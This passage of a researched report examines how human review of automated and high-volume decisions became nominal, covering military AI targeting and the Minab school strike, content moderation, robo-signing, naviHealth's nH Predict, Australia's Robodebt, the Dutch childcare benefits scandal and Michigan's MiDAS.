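The United States used AI on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The Americans used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets, rank them and propose munitions. It condenses hours or days of planning into minutes and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents.

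American commanders say that humans make every final decision. Pentagon officials also say that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which summarises Bloomberg reporting. These statements describe a person in the loop but not how much that person examines.

Before the war, an American army corps that was testing Maven set itself a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who described the goal in a 2024 study, said it covered both choosing and dismissing targets. A person working alone would have to make a decision every 3.6 seconds to meet it. But Probasco also described a targeting team of about 20 people, who would each have about 72 seconds per decision if they divided the work equally. The goal also came from exercises, so it doesn't show how fast anyone worked during the war.

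The strike totals are no better as a measure of review time. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many of them had been on American lists long before. Albergotti explains that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, keeps a list of fixed targets that analysts have compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would normally recheck these targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They have much less time for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a moving missile launcher, and the military mainly uses AI for these.

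Steven Feldstein, a former American official who studies military technology, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate. He gave no measurement, and no leaked log comparable to Cigna's spreadsheet has appeared. Critics at a Washington hearing in September similarly warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

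### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials speaking to reporters attributed the strike to the United States, but the Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the US government did not answer the mission's requests for information.

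Nobody has established that AI selected the school or contributed to the mistake, though many critics blamed it. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, and most of what is publicly known comes from anonymous officials. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably a common human one and was unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, for missing changes in satellite images and failing to record public information about the school. O'Connor, however, writes that media accounts citing American officials attributed the strike partly to over-reliance on AI. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials have said Maven helped identify the campaign's top-priority targets. Maven could therefore have moved an old entry up the list, but there is no public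 evidence that it did.

There is much better evidence that the American target database was out of date. The site had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. An analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but recorded this in a tool not connected to the official database. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. American doctrine includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

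The changes to the school were visible in satellite images. An analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016, and its play area appears on Google Earth by 2017. The Decoder cites a report that the Americans used seven-year-old imagery. If so, that imagery should have shown the separate entrances and play area, and someone might have noticed the changes by comparing it with older images.

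Commanders may also have had a warning. Sources told CNN that senior officers bypassed alerts that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this account is right, the failure was more like a doctor overriding a correct drug alert than an officer approving a machine's bad suggestion.

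A slower campaign might have given them time to act on the alerts, so the pace may have mattered even if AI didn't choose the target. But analysts had had years to correct the entry. A commander who received the entry lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and studying the same wrong information for longer would not have provided it.

The military has since made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World, the system can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian, though it can't correct the official database. Whether this helps will depend partly on whether commanders heed the warnings and on what the military learns from its mistakes. Cohen's sources said that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official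 replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

### Content moderators

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Software flags many of the posts they see and users report others, so part of the job is to check whether the software was right.

Reported decision times for Facebook moderators range from ten seconds per item to more than two minutes. In 2017 moderators told the Guardian that they often had "just 10 seconds" to decide. Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019), an investigation for The Verge, described a moderator at a contractor in Phoenix who spent less than 30 seconds on each item, up to 400 times a day. In 2022 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that a contractor in Nairobi expected moderators to take about 50 seconds.

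The average pace across Facebook appears to have been slower. Paul Barrett of New York University reported in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) that about 15,000 moderators reviewed some three million items a day. That is 200 items each, or 2 minutes 24 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift if everyone worked every day, and about 1 minute 43 seconds if they worked five days a week. These averages include breaks, training and waiting, whereas the moderators were describing only the time they spent looking at a post. Even in Phoenix, 400 items at 30 seconds each would fill only 3 hours 20 minutes of a shift.

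Facebook denied that it set quotas. Ellen Silver, a vice president, wrote in 2018 that the company gave reviewers only general guidelines on timing and encouraged them to take the time they needed. She added that a reviewer can recognise nudity within seconds, whereas impersonation may take much longer. That is a fair objection to judging every decision by one average, but it doesn't address moderators' claims that their employers, usually contractors, tracked their speed anyway.

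Moderators also have accuracy targets. Newton reported that the target in Phoenix was 95% and that actual scores usually ranged from the high 80s to the low 90s. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, and Barrett used that rate to calculate about 300,000 mistakes a day. Accuracy scores measure how often an auditor who rechecks a sample of decisions agrees with the moderator, so they can be high even if the moderator misses most of the harmful posts.

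The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each EU language, and accuracy indicators and possible error rates for their automated tools, but not the time per decision. The reports are more useful for tracking staff numbers. X, formerly Twitter, listed 2,294 moderators for the EU in its first report in 2023, compared with 6,125 at TikTok. In May 2024 the European Commission said that X had since cut its team by almost 20% and reduced the EU languages it covered from 11 to 7.

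If the number of posts for review stays the same, a 20% cut in moderators leaves 20% less time per post, so 50 seconds becomes 40. Losing the moderators who read a particular language may do more damage, because extra seconds don't help someone who can't read the post. But a platform can send fewer posts to people. When TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in London, it said that automation already made over 85% of its removals. If software handles the easy posts, the remaining ones are harder and take longer to review. The average time per post could then rise without moderators becoming more careful, and readers of the published reports couldn't tell whether moderators were catching more of the software's mistakes.

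### Interpreting seconds per decision

A doctor can average 1.2 seconds per claim without spending 1.2 seconds on any of them. A doctor who takes a minute to sign a batch of 50 has that average. A doctor who passes 95 claims out of 100 in 0.2 seconds each and studies the other five for 20 seconds each has almost exactly the same one. The former Cigna doctors' accounts fit the batch much better, since they said nobody opened the files. To tell the two apart from records alone, an auditor would need the start and end time of every decision, and even those can mislead if a reviewer leaves a file open over lunch.

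Reviewers who talk to journalists are a self-selected group. Someone who felt ashamed of approving targets in 20 seconds has a reason to come forward that a more careful colleague lacks, and reporters tend to quote the most striking number they hear. Cigna's spreadsheet is less open to this objection because the company compiled it for its own use, though whoever leaked it may have picked an unusual period. The organisations could settle some of these disputes by releasing complete logs. Until they do, the public has to rely on the critics' figures, though the organisations' silence doesn't prove the critics right. Armies in particular have other reasons for secrecy.

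A short review is a problem only if the task needs a longer one. No doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, Cigna's doctors did not read the files. But that average doesn't show whether the denials were wrong. Finding out would require independent doctors to read the files for a random sample of the denials. If they disagreed with 2% of the decisions, Cigna would have wrongly denied about 6,000 of the 300,000 claims, and if they disagreed with 40%, about 120,000.

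## Documents showing why organisations keep review symbolic

Internal emails, staff appraisals and sworn testimony sometimes show why an organisation still wanted a signature on a file that nobody had read. A log of seconds per decision can show that the file went unread, but not the reason for the signature. Most such emails, appraisals and testimony come out through lawsuits and official investigations, so they mainly cover organisations that were already in trouble.

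### Robo-signing

In about half of American states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. Judges usually decide these cases without a trial, relying on an affidavit in which an employee swears, from personal knowledge, that the lender holds the mortgage and the borrower is behind on payments. The affidavit replaces a witness whom the borrower's lawyer could have questioned.

Jeffrey Stephan signed foreclosure affidavits for the mortgage company GMAC. In a June 2010 deposition, which appears in ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, he testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and possibly 10,000. According to the ABA Journal, his job was to read each one for accuracy and legal justification, but neither he nor his team verified them. In a 160-hour month, he would have had 58 to 96 seconds per document if he did nothing else.

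The practice became known as robo-signing, although it needed no AI. The Office of Inspector General at the US housing department (HUD), which had insured many of the loans, investigated the five largest companies involved. Its *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) describes interviews with 22 signers, some of whom had signed up to 600 documents a day. Most checked only that their own name was typed correctly.

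Wells Fargo needed someone to sign because the court required a sworn statement, but signers could skip reading the document because a judge couldn't tell from the page whether anyone had read it. The bank gave some signers the title "vice president of loan documentation", which carried no duty except signing. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

Reading the affidavits would have taken up bank staff's time. In March 2008, after signers complained about their workload, managers cut the turnaround from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. In an email, they promised to deliver documents by 9 a.m., asked for them back by noon and suggested setting aside 30 minutes. Signers often had more than 100 affidavits, so 30 minutes would leave less than 18 seconds for each.

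Bank of America also measured speed. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) quotes staff appraisals that set a standard of 49 affidavits an hour, or 73 seconds each. Quality control employees testified that they focused on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible.

Many of the unread figures may have been roughly right. Investigators checked seven Bank of America affidavits that stated what the borrower owed. The unpaid principal matched the bank's insurance claim in all seven, and the errors in interest ranged from $16 to $470. Seven cases are too few to establish an error rate, but by the break-even formula, a bank that expects small errors has little reason to pay for careful reading, especially when the borrower bears the loss. The court still lacked the evidence it thought it had, because the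 employee who signed had no personal knowledge of the debt.

In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with the five companies. Besides relief for borrowers, it set standards for handling foreclosures, and an independent monitor oversaw compliance. Signers had to review reliable evidence before swearing to it. The law had already required employees to tell the truth, but the settlement also dealt with the reasons they had stopped reading the documents. The companies had to employ enough people, give them reasonable time to verify documents and stop paying incentives that rewarded volume over care.

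Training alone had achieved less at Wells Fargo, which began teaching signers to verify figures in October 2010. The inspector general worried that they were checking affidavits against a computer summary instead of the underlying records. Reuters later identified at least six known robo-signers who were still signing thousands of mortgage assignments, the documents that record who owns a loan.

### How long a lawyer spent on each lawsuit

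American debt collectors also have a reason to want a lawyer's signature without the lawyer's review. A letter from a lawyer implies that the lawyer has looked at the debt and may sue, so it frightens people more than a letter from a collection agency. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court considered the case of a lawyer who let an agency print his signature on about a million letters a year. He had approved the template but did not review the debtors' files. The court held that the letters were misleading, and later courts developed the ruling into a requirement of "meaningful attorney involvement".

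In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014), a New Jersey lawyer had spent about four seconds reviewing a complaint, one of 673 he reviewed that day. Software and non-lawyer staff had already prepared and screened it. The judge ruled that a lawyer who signs a complaint implicitly represents that he has meaningfully reviewed it, and that four seconds was not enough. An appeals court later sent the case back for the judge to consider whether the debtor had standing to sue.

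The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, made a similar accusation against the Georgia firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates in 2014. It alleged that one lawyer had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years, which is less than two minutes per lawsuit even if the lawyer did no other work. The firm settled in 2015, paid a $3.1 million penalty and agreed not to sue without reviewing specific documents about the debt.

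Courts don't always require a lawyer to study every file. In 2018 a federal judge in Ohio rejected the Bureau's case against another firm, Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, over letters sent on its letterhead. The judge found that the firm's lawyers were meaningfully involved in the collection process as a whole, even though they did not review each account before a letter went out. The ruling gives weight to designing and supervising a process, as does the "systemic" layer of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. The case for relying on this kind of oversight is stronger for letters, which debtors can answer, than for lawsuits, which many debtors lose by not responding.

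### naviHealth's targets

The robo-signers had no time to question the documents they signed. Staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, examined patients' records but had a reason not to disagree with the algorithm.

naviHealth managed rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older Americans. Its nH Predict algorithm compared each patient with a database of six million others and estimated how many days they would need in a nursing home. A case manager gathered the records, ran the algorithm, and either pressed for more time or recommended ending payment. One of the company's physicians made the final decision.

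Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the medical news site STAT, obtained documents showing that in 2022 case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023 the company tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to each case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for about 101.

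One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with a projected stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same projection, their projected stays would total 459 days, and the 1% margin would be less than five days. An extra week for one patient would exceed that margin. A case manager could still request it, but would have to offset it with shorter stays for other patients or explain the missed target to a supervisor.

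Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including one for length of stay, and for filing documents late. UnitedHealth denied giving employees incentives to use the algorithm to deny care. naviHealth said the target was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The documents are strong evidence that the target existed, but the evidence of what happened to employees who missed it comes mainly from former staff.

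The physicians were supposed to be a second check. When employees complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of the complaint and that it trained its physicians to read all the records. The employee who knew the patient had a reason to agree with the algorithm and, if the supervisor was right, the physician who could overrule it may not have read the file.

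The target also made the algorithm harder to evaluate. If staff work to discharge patients on the predicted date, the predictions will look accurate whether or not the patients are ready to leave. An auditor would have to examine what happened to patients after discharge.

### The Senate report and the lawsuit

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, refused 8.7% of requests for admission to rehabilitation and similar care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its refusal rate for all kinds of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. Its refusal rate for nursing home requests rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them.

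The timing doesn't prove that an algorithm caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions, and all the insurers said that only people could issue final denials. The report's account of the length-of-stay targets comes from news coverage. It warns that reviewers may face pressure to "rubber-stamp" algorithms' recommendations, and recommends that insurers' internal committees write rules against undue influence.

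In 2026 two senators asked the insurers what they had done about such influence. They also cited newer data showing that Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, had refused 13.5% of nursing home requests, up from 6.3% in 2022 (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*).

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. The surviving claims are for breach of the insurance contract, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The complaint alleges that about 90% of challenged denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). People often quote the 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only the appealed denials.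 On these figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong, and the appealed cases may not be typical, as with Cigna.

### Paying vendors from the savings

Traditional Medicare seldom requires doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the government began a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies in the pilot use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's rules.

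Under the pilot's terms, Medicare pays each company a share of the money saved when its reviews prevent unnecessary care, and adjusts the payment for quality. Suppose the share is 10% and the AI flags a $10,000 operation as doubtful. If the clinician agrees and the operation doesn't go ahead, the company earns $1,000 before any adjustment. If the clinician finds that the patient needs the operation, the company has paid for the clinician's time and earns nothing from that request.

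The payment rule shows what the company gains from a refusal, but it doesn't show how the company's clinicians behave. A company could shield them from this incentive by paying them a fixed salary and checking their approvals and refusals equally. Medicare's quality adjustment and its power to audit the companies may also discourage wrongful refusals. But a company that wanted to maximise short-term income would have little reason to encourage clinicians to overrule the AI in the patient's favour.

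### Four incentives

Saving labour is the clearest motive in the Wells Fargo email, since managers shortened the deadline after staff said they couldn't keep up. Anything that made checking less laborious would weaken this incentive.

Cheaper checking would do less to improve review where an organisation mainly needs to satisfy a legal requirement. Such an organisation has no reason to pay for more review than a court or regulator can verify. Wells Fargo gave employees the title "vice president" so that they could sign documents. Cigna's PxDx denials may be another example, since doctors signed them without opening the files.

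A reviewer can also absorb blame. In a 2019 essay about accidents, Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone. Elish argues that when designers, managers and machines share control, people still tend to hold the nearest operator responsible. One of the accidents is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation, and much of the blame fell on them. Another example is the Uber test driver in Tempe, whom prosecutors charged. An organisation may benefit from a moral crumple zone without having meant to create it.

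No document in these cases states that a reviewer was there to take the blame. The closest is a set of UnitedHealthcare committee minutes from April 2021, quoted in the Senate report. The committee was considering software that directs clinicians to relevant evidence in a patient's file. When members asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for verifying the evidence. They were also told that the software shortened reviews by six to ten minutes. The clinician would therefore remain responsible for the software's mistakes while spending less time on each review, though the time saved may have come from searching for evidence rather than checking it.

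naviHealth's 2023 performance goals document the remaining incentive, which is to penalise employees who override the machine. This can affect even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time. Hiring more case managers would not remove it, because each would still have to stay within 1% of the algorithm.

### Neglect or design

Managers may also have expected review to work. One Bank of America manager testified that a vice president had told her the figures were already verified and that she only had to sign. Staff in India were responsible for verifying them, although employees couldn't explain how that was done. At Chase, a signer testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". In a chain like this, each person can honestly believe that someone else has checked.

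UnitedHealth's managers may have believed something similar. Some nursing homes keep patients longer than necessary, and most patients would rather be at home. When UnitedHealthcare tested another model and refusals rose, the committee attributed the increase in its minutes to evidence that reviewers had previously missed. If the committee was right, the software had improved the review.

Managers' response to learning that reviewers weren't checking is better evidence of their intentions than the failure itself. At Wells Fargo, a mid-level manager began a two-week study in which her team read and verified each affidavit, to find out how many staff the work required. A backlog built up within days. Senior managers discovered the study, ordered her to stop and told her to go back to signing without reading. If her account is accurate, the senior managers can't have believed that the signers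 were checking. The inspector general did not show the bank a draft, so the report does not include the bank's response.

What an organisation measures can also indicate how seriously it takes review. A company that relies on its reviewers to catch errors should want to know how many they miss, and should worry as much about patients sent home too early as about those who stay too long. naviHealth tracked length of stay and appeals closely, but told STAT that it did not know its denial rates. The omission looks more deliberate than careless, though a company may also measure costs simply because they are easier to count than harm.

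The UnitedHealth lawsuit may produce more direct evidence. In March 2026 the court granted, at least in part, the plaintiffs' requests for six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs can investigate the algorithm's development goals and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgement. The order did not decide who was right, and in September the court was still setting deadlines for expert evidence. The documents would support the plaintiffs if they show that the company planned on physicians spending less time per case while denials rose, but would support UnitedHealth if they show that it checked how patients fared after discharge and changed its targets when patients did badly.

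## Public inquiries into automated welfare decisions

A public inquiry can usually demand documents itself and question the people who wrote them, so it can show at which step a human check failed. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs, by contrast, had to ask a judge to order the release of each category of documents. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) received over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Parliamentary committees and a regulator investigated the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The evidence on MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, is thinner and comes from state auditors, lawsuits and the agency's own review.

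### How Robodebt produced debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the earnings people declared with the annual totals their employers reported to the tax office. Staff treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further, and reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve large overpayments. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

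Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, the employer's total became enough to create a debt. If the recipient didn't explain the mismatch, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights in the period, often a whole year, and recalculated the benefit.

As a simplified example, suppose a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Averaged over the whole year, the $26,000 in earnings comes to $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be only $50, so the system calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights. The person is billed $5,850 despite owing nothing, possibly with a 10% penalty on top.

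Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay. The department had reason to know this before it started. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Some of the differences may have been small, but the department had no grounds for treating the averaged figure as proof.

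Officers no longer had to examine the file or write to the employer. Instead, recipients had to disprove the figure online, sometimes five years later, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. To save money, staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year.

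In the pilots, about 60% of people had not responded. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. Other people confirmed the annual total, which was correct, but had not been warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how this phase calculated debts and notified people of them, in a passage quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

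### Staff who had to apply the rule

Robodebt's errors also occurred in phases that involved people. From July 2015, staff ran a manual version that already relied on averaging. After a public outcry in early 2017, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years, between 52% and 66% of debts still involved averaging.

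An officer could carry out that step correctly and still approve a false debt, because the officer was checking whether the case met the conditions for averaging, not whether the person owed money. The department accepted averaging as a "last resort" when a recipient had not supplied other information.

Some staff noticed the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor in early 2016 that the process couldn't gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who the Commission found had failed to engage with her concerns. Taylor had the knowledge and motive that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective reviewer, but she had no power to change the rule.

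### Lawyers, ministers and the ombudsman

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, the social services minister, was briefed that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that Cabinet considered a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that how overpayments were calculated would not change. The Commission found that this misled Cabinet, and that Morrison allowed it by not asking about the contradiction. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

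When criticism grew in 2017, one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice wrote a new opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. It cited no legislation or case law, and the Commission concluded that she had written it under pressure. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department paid the bill but never had the draft finalised, and averaging continued for more than a year.

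The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, began investigating Robodebt in early 2017. He asked the Department of Social Services for its legal advice. Officials sent the favourable opinion and held back the unfavourable one. When he pressed them, they sent both and falsely claimed that the human services department had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In his report that April, he accepted that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers and officials cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound. In 2019 the Ombudsman planned to raise the question of legality in a follow-up report, but dropped that part after the head of the human services department objected.

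Robodebt formally had several layers of review, but the reviewers were not independent. The Ombudsman relied on assurances from the departments, and a later minister, Michael Keenan, relied on the Ombudsman's report and on a briefing that called the legal basis "sound". If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a mistake, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time, but that calculation does not apply when reviewers rely on each other's conclusions.

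### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

Recipients could also appeal to the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which did catch the error. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records.

The department followed such directions for the person who had appealed and continued averaging for everyone else. It did not challenge Carney's ruling, and its own lawyers saw no grounds to. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, other recipients could not cite the ruling, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about it. An appeal to the second level could have settled the question for all cases, but only the losing side had a reason to appeal, and the department preferred to accept its losses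 without publicity. The Commission described this as a systemic failure on which "individual recourse to review could make no impression".

The department tried the same approach in the Federal Court. When one recipient sued in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt, eventually to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, wrote that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In November 2019, five years after the first legal warning, the government stopped relying on averaged income alone and settled Amato's case, with a court declaration that it had not been enough to establish her debt.

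### What Australia did afterwards

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.75 billion of debts. It had expected Robodebt to save A$4.77 billion. The Commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million, so the scheme lost about A$565 million. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

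The Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, referred some individuals to other bodies. In 2024 Australia's public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made several recommendations about checks that had failed. It proposed a legal duty for departments to assist the Ombudsman, publication of significant first-level tribunal decisions, and a body to audit automated decisions. It also asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automation, with published rules and a clear route to review. The government accepted 56 recommendations at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making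 laws*. But an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) says that neither the framework nor the auditing body has appeared. It adds that under newer automated programs, a reviewer who disagrees with a decision can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. If that is accurate, these reviewers have even less power than Carney had.

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney considers whether the reforms would prevent a repeat, and thinks they protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. This fits the history of his own ruling, since the tribunal could correct a debt but not stop the program.

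### The Dutch risk model and its reviewers

In the Netherlands, the state pays parents an allowance towards childcare and recovers the money if they turn out not to qualify. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits service of the tax authority used a model each month to score childcare and rent allowance applications by their risk of error. Staff checked each of the highest-scoring applications by hand, and the model didn't decide whether anyone qualified.

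The benefits service's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) later examined how staff had handled these cases. The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, and staff reduced or stopped the allowance in 60% to 70% of them. That rate alone could suggest that the model was good at finding errors.

The files suggest another explanation. The researchers' sample included 100 cases in which staff had stopped a childcare allowance after the model selected it. Staff had written to 92 of the parents for information, and 88 of them had not replied in full. The law required a reminder before staff could stop the payment, but only six of the 88 got one. In some work processes, staff sent the reminder and stopped the payment at the same time. A parent could therefore lose the allowance for not answering a letter, without anyone establishing that the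 application was wrong.

Amnesty International reported in 2021 that caseworkers received no information about why the model had given an application a high risk score. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The benefits service found no mention of nationality in the 2,400 files it examined, and took this as a sign that nationality played no part in the manual check. But if caseworkers didn't know that nationality had raised the score, they couldn't allow for it.

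A parliamentary committee concluded in 2024 that the authorities had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. Staff labelled some parents as showing "intent or gross negligence", which could bar them from a personal repayment plan. They applied this label in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases the model selected, or about 12%. At times, they treated a debt above a certain size as enough evidence of intent or gross negligence.

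The model was discriminatory, but it may not have been the main cause of the harm. In the childcare sample, excluding cases chosen because the parents were known victims of the scandal, the government had recognised as victims 146 of 500 applicants selected by the model and 145 of 500 selected mainly because they received large allowances. The study found no sign that staff treated the model's cases more harshly than others. This is a weak defence, because staff applied the same strict rules to both groups and the study didn't assess whether any individual decision was right. It does suggest that a fairer model would have sent different families to the same damaging review.

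### Why Dutch appeals failed

Parents could object to the benefits service and then go to court, but most did neither. The 93,000 selected applications led to only 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. In the sample of 100 stopped childcare allowances, 30 parents objected and the service accepted 21 of the objections.

Parents who went to court faced a different problem. The benefits service read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the entire allowance. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €9,000, and the parent can prove paying only €2,500 of the remaining €3,000. The parent would owe €375 if the allowance shrank in proportion to the proven costs, but owed the full €9,000 under the all-or-nothing reading.

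The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld that strict reading of the law until October 2019, and later acknowledged that it had done so for too long. Under it, a caseworker who checked every receipt correctly would have reached the same ruinous result, as would a lower court that followed the Council. The judges were independent and could have intervened, but they thought the law left them no choice.

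In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, and a lawyer inside the benefits service wrote a memo to similar effect, but neither led to prompt redress for the families. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the chairman of the data protection authority said the service had misled his investigators several times. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful use of personal data. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the benefits service, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

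### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of unemployment fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Claimants who later sued described a process much like Robodebt. They alleged that the system spread a person's pay for a quarter evenly across its weeks, so someone who had worked before losing a job seemed to have worked while claiming benefits. They said the system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. A federal appeals court let their case go ahead in 2019.

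State records show that a fault in importing data often left MiDAS without the information it needed to decide a case, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. A person reviewing such a file might have noticed the gap, but nobody reviewed the cases that MiDAS decided automatically.

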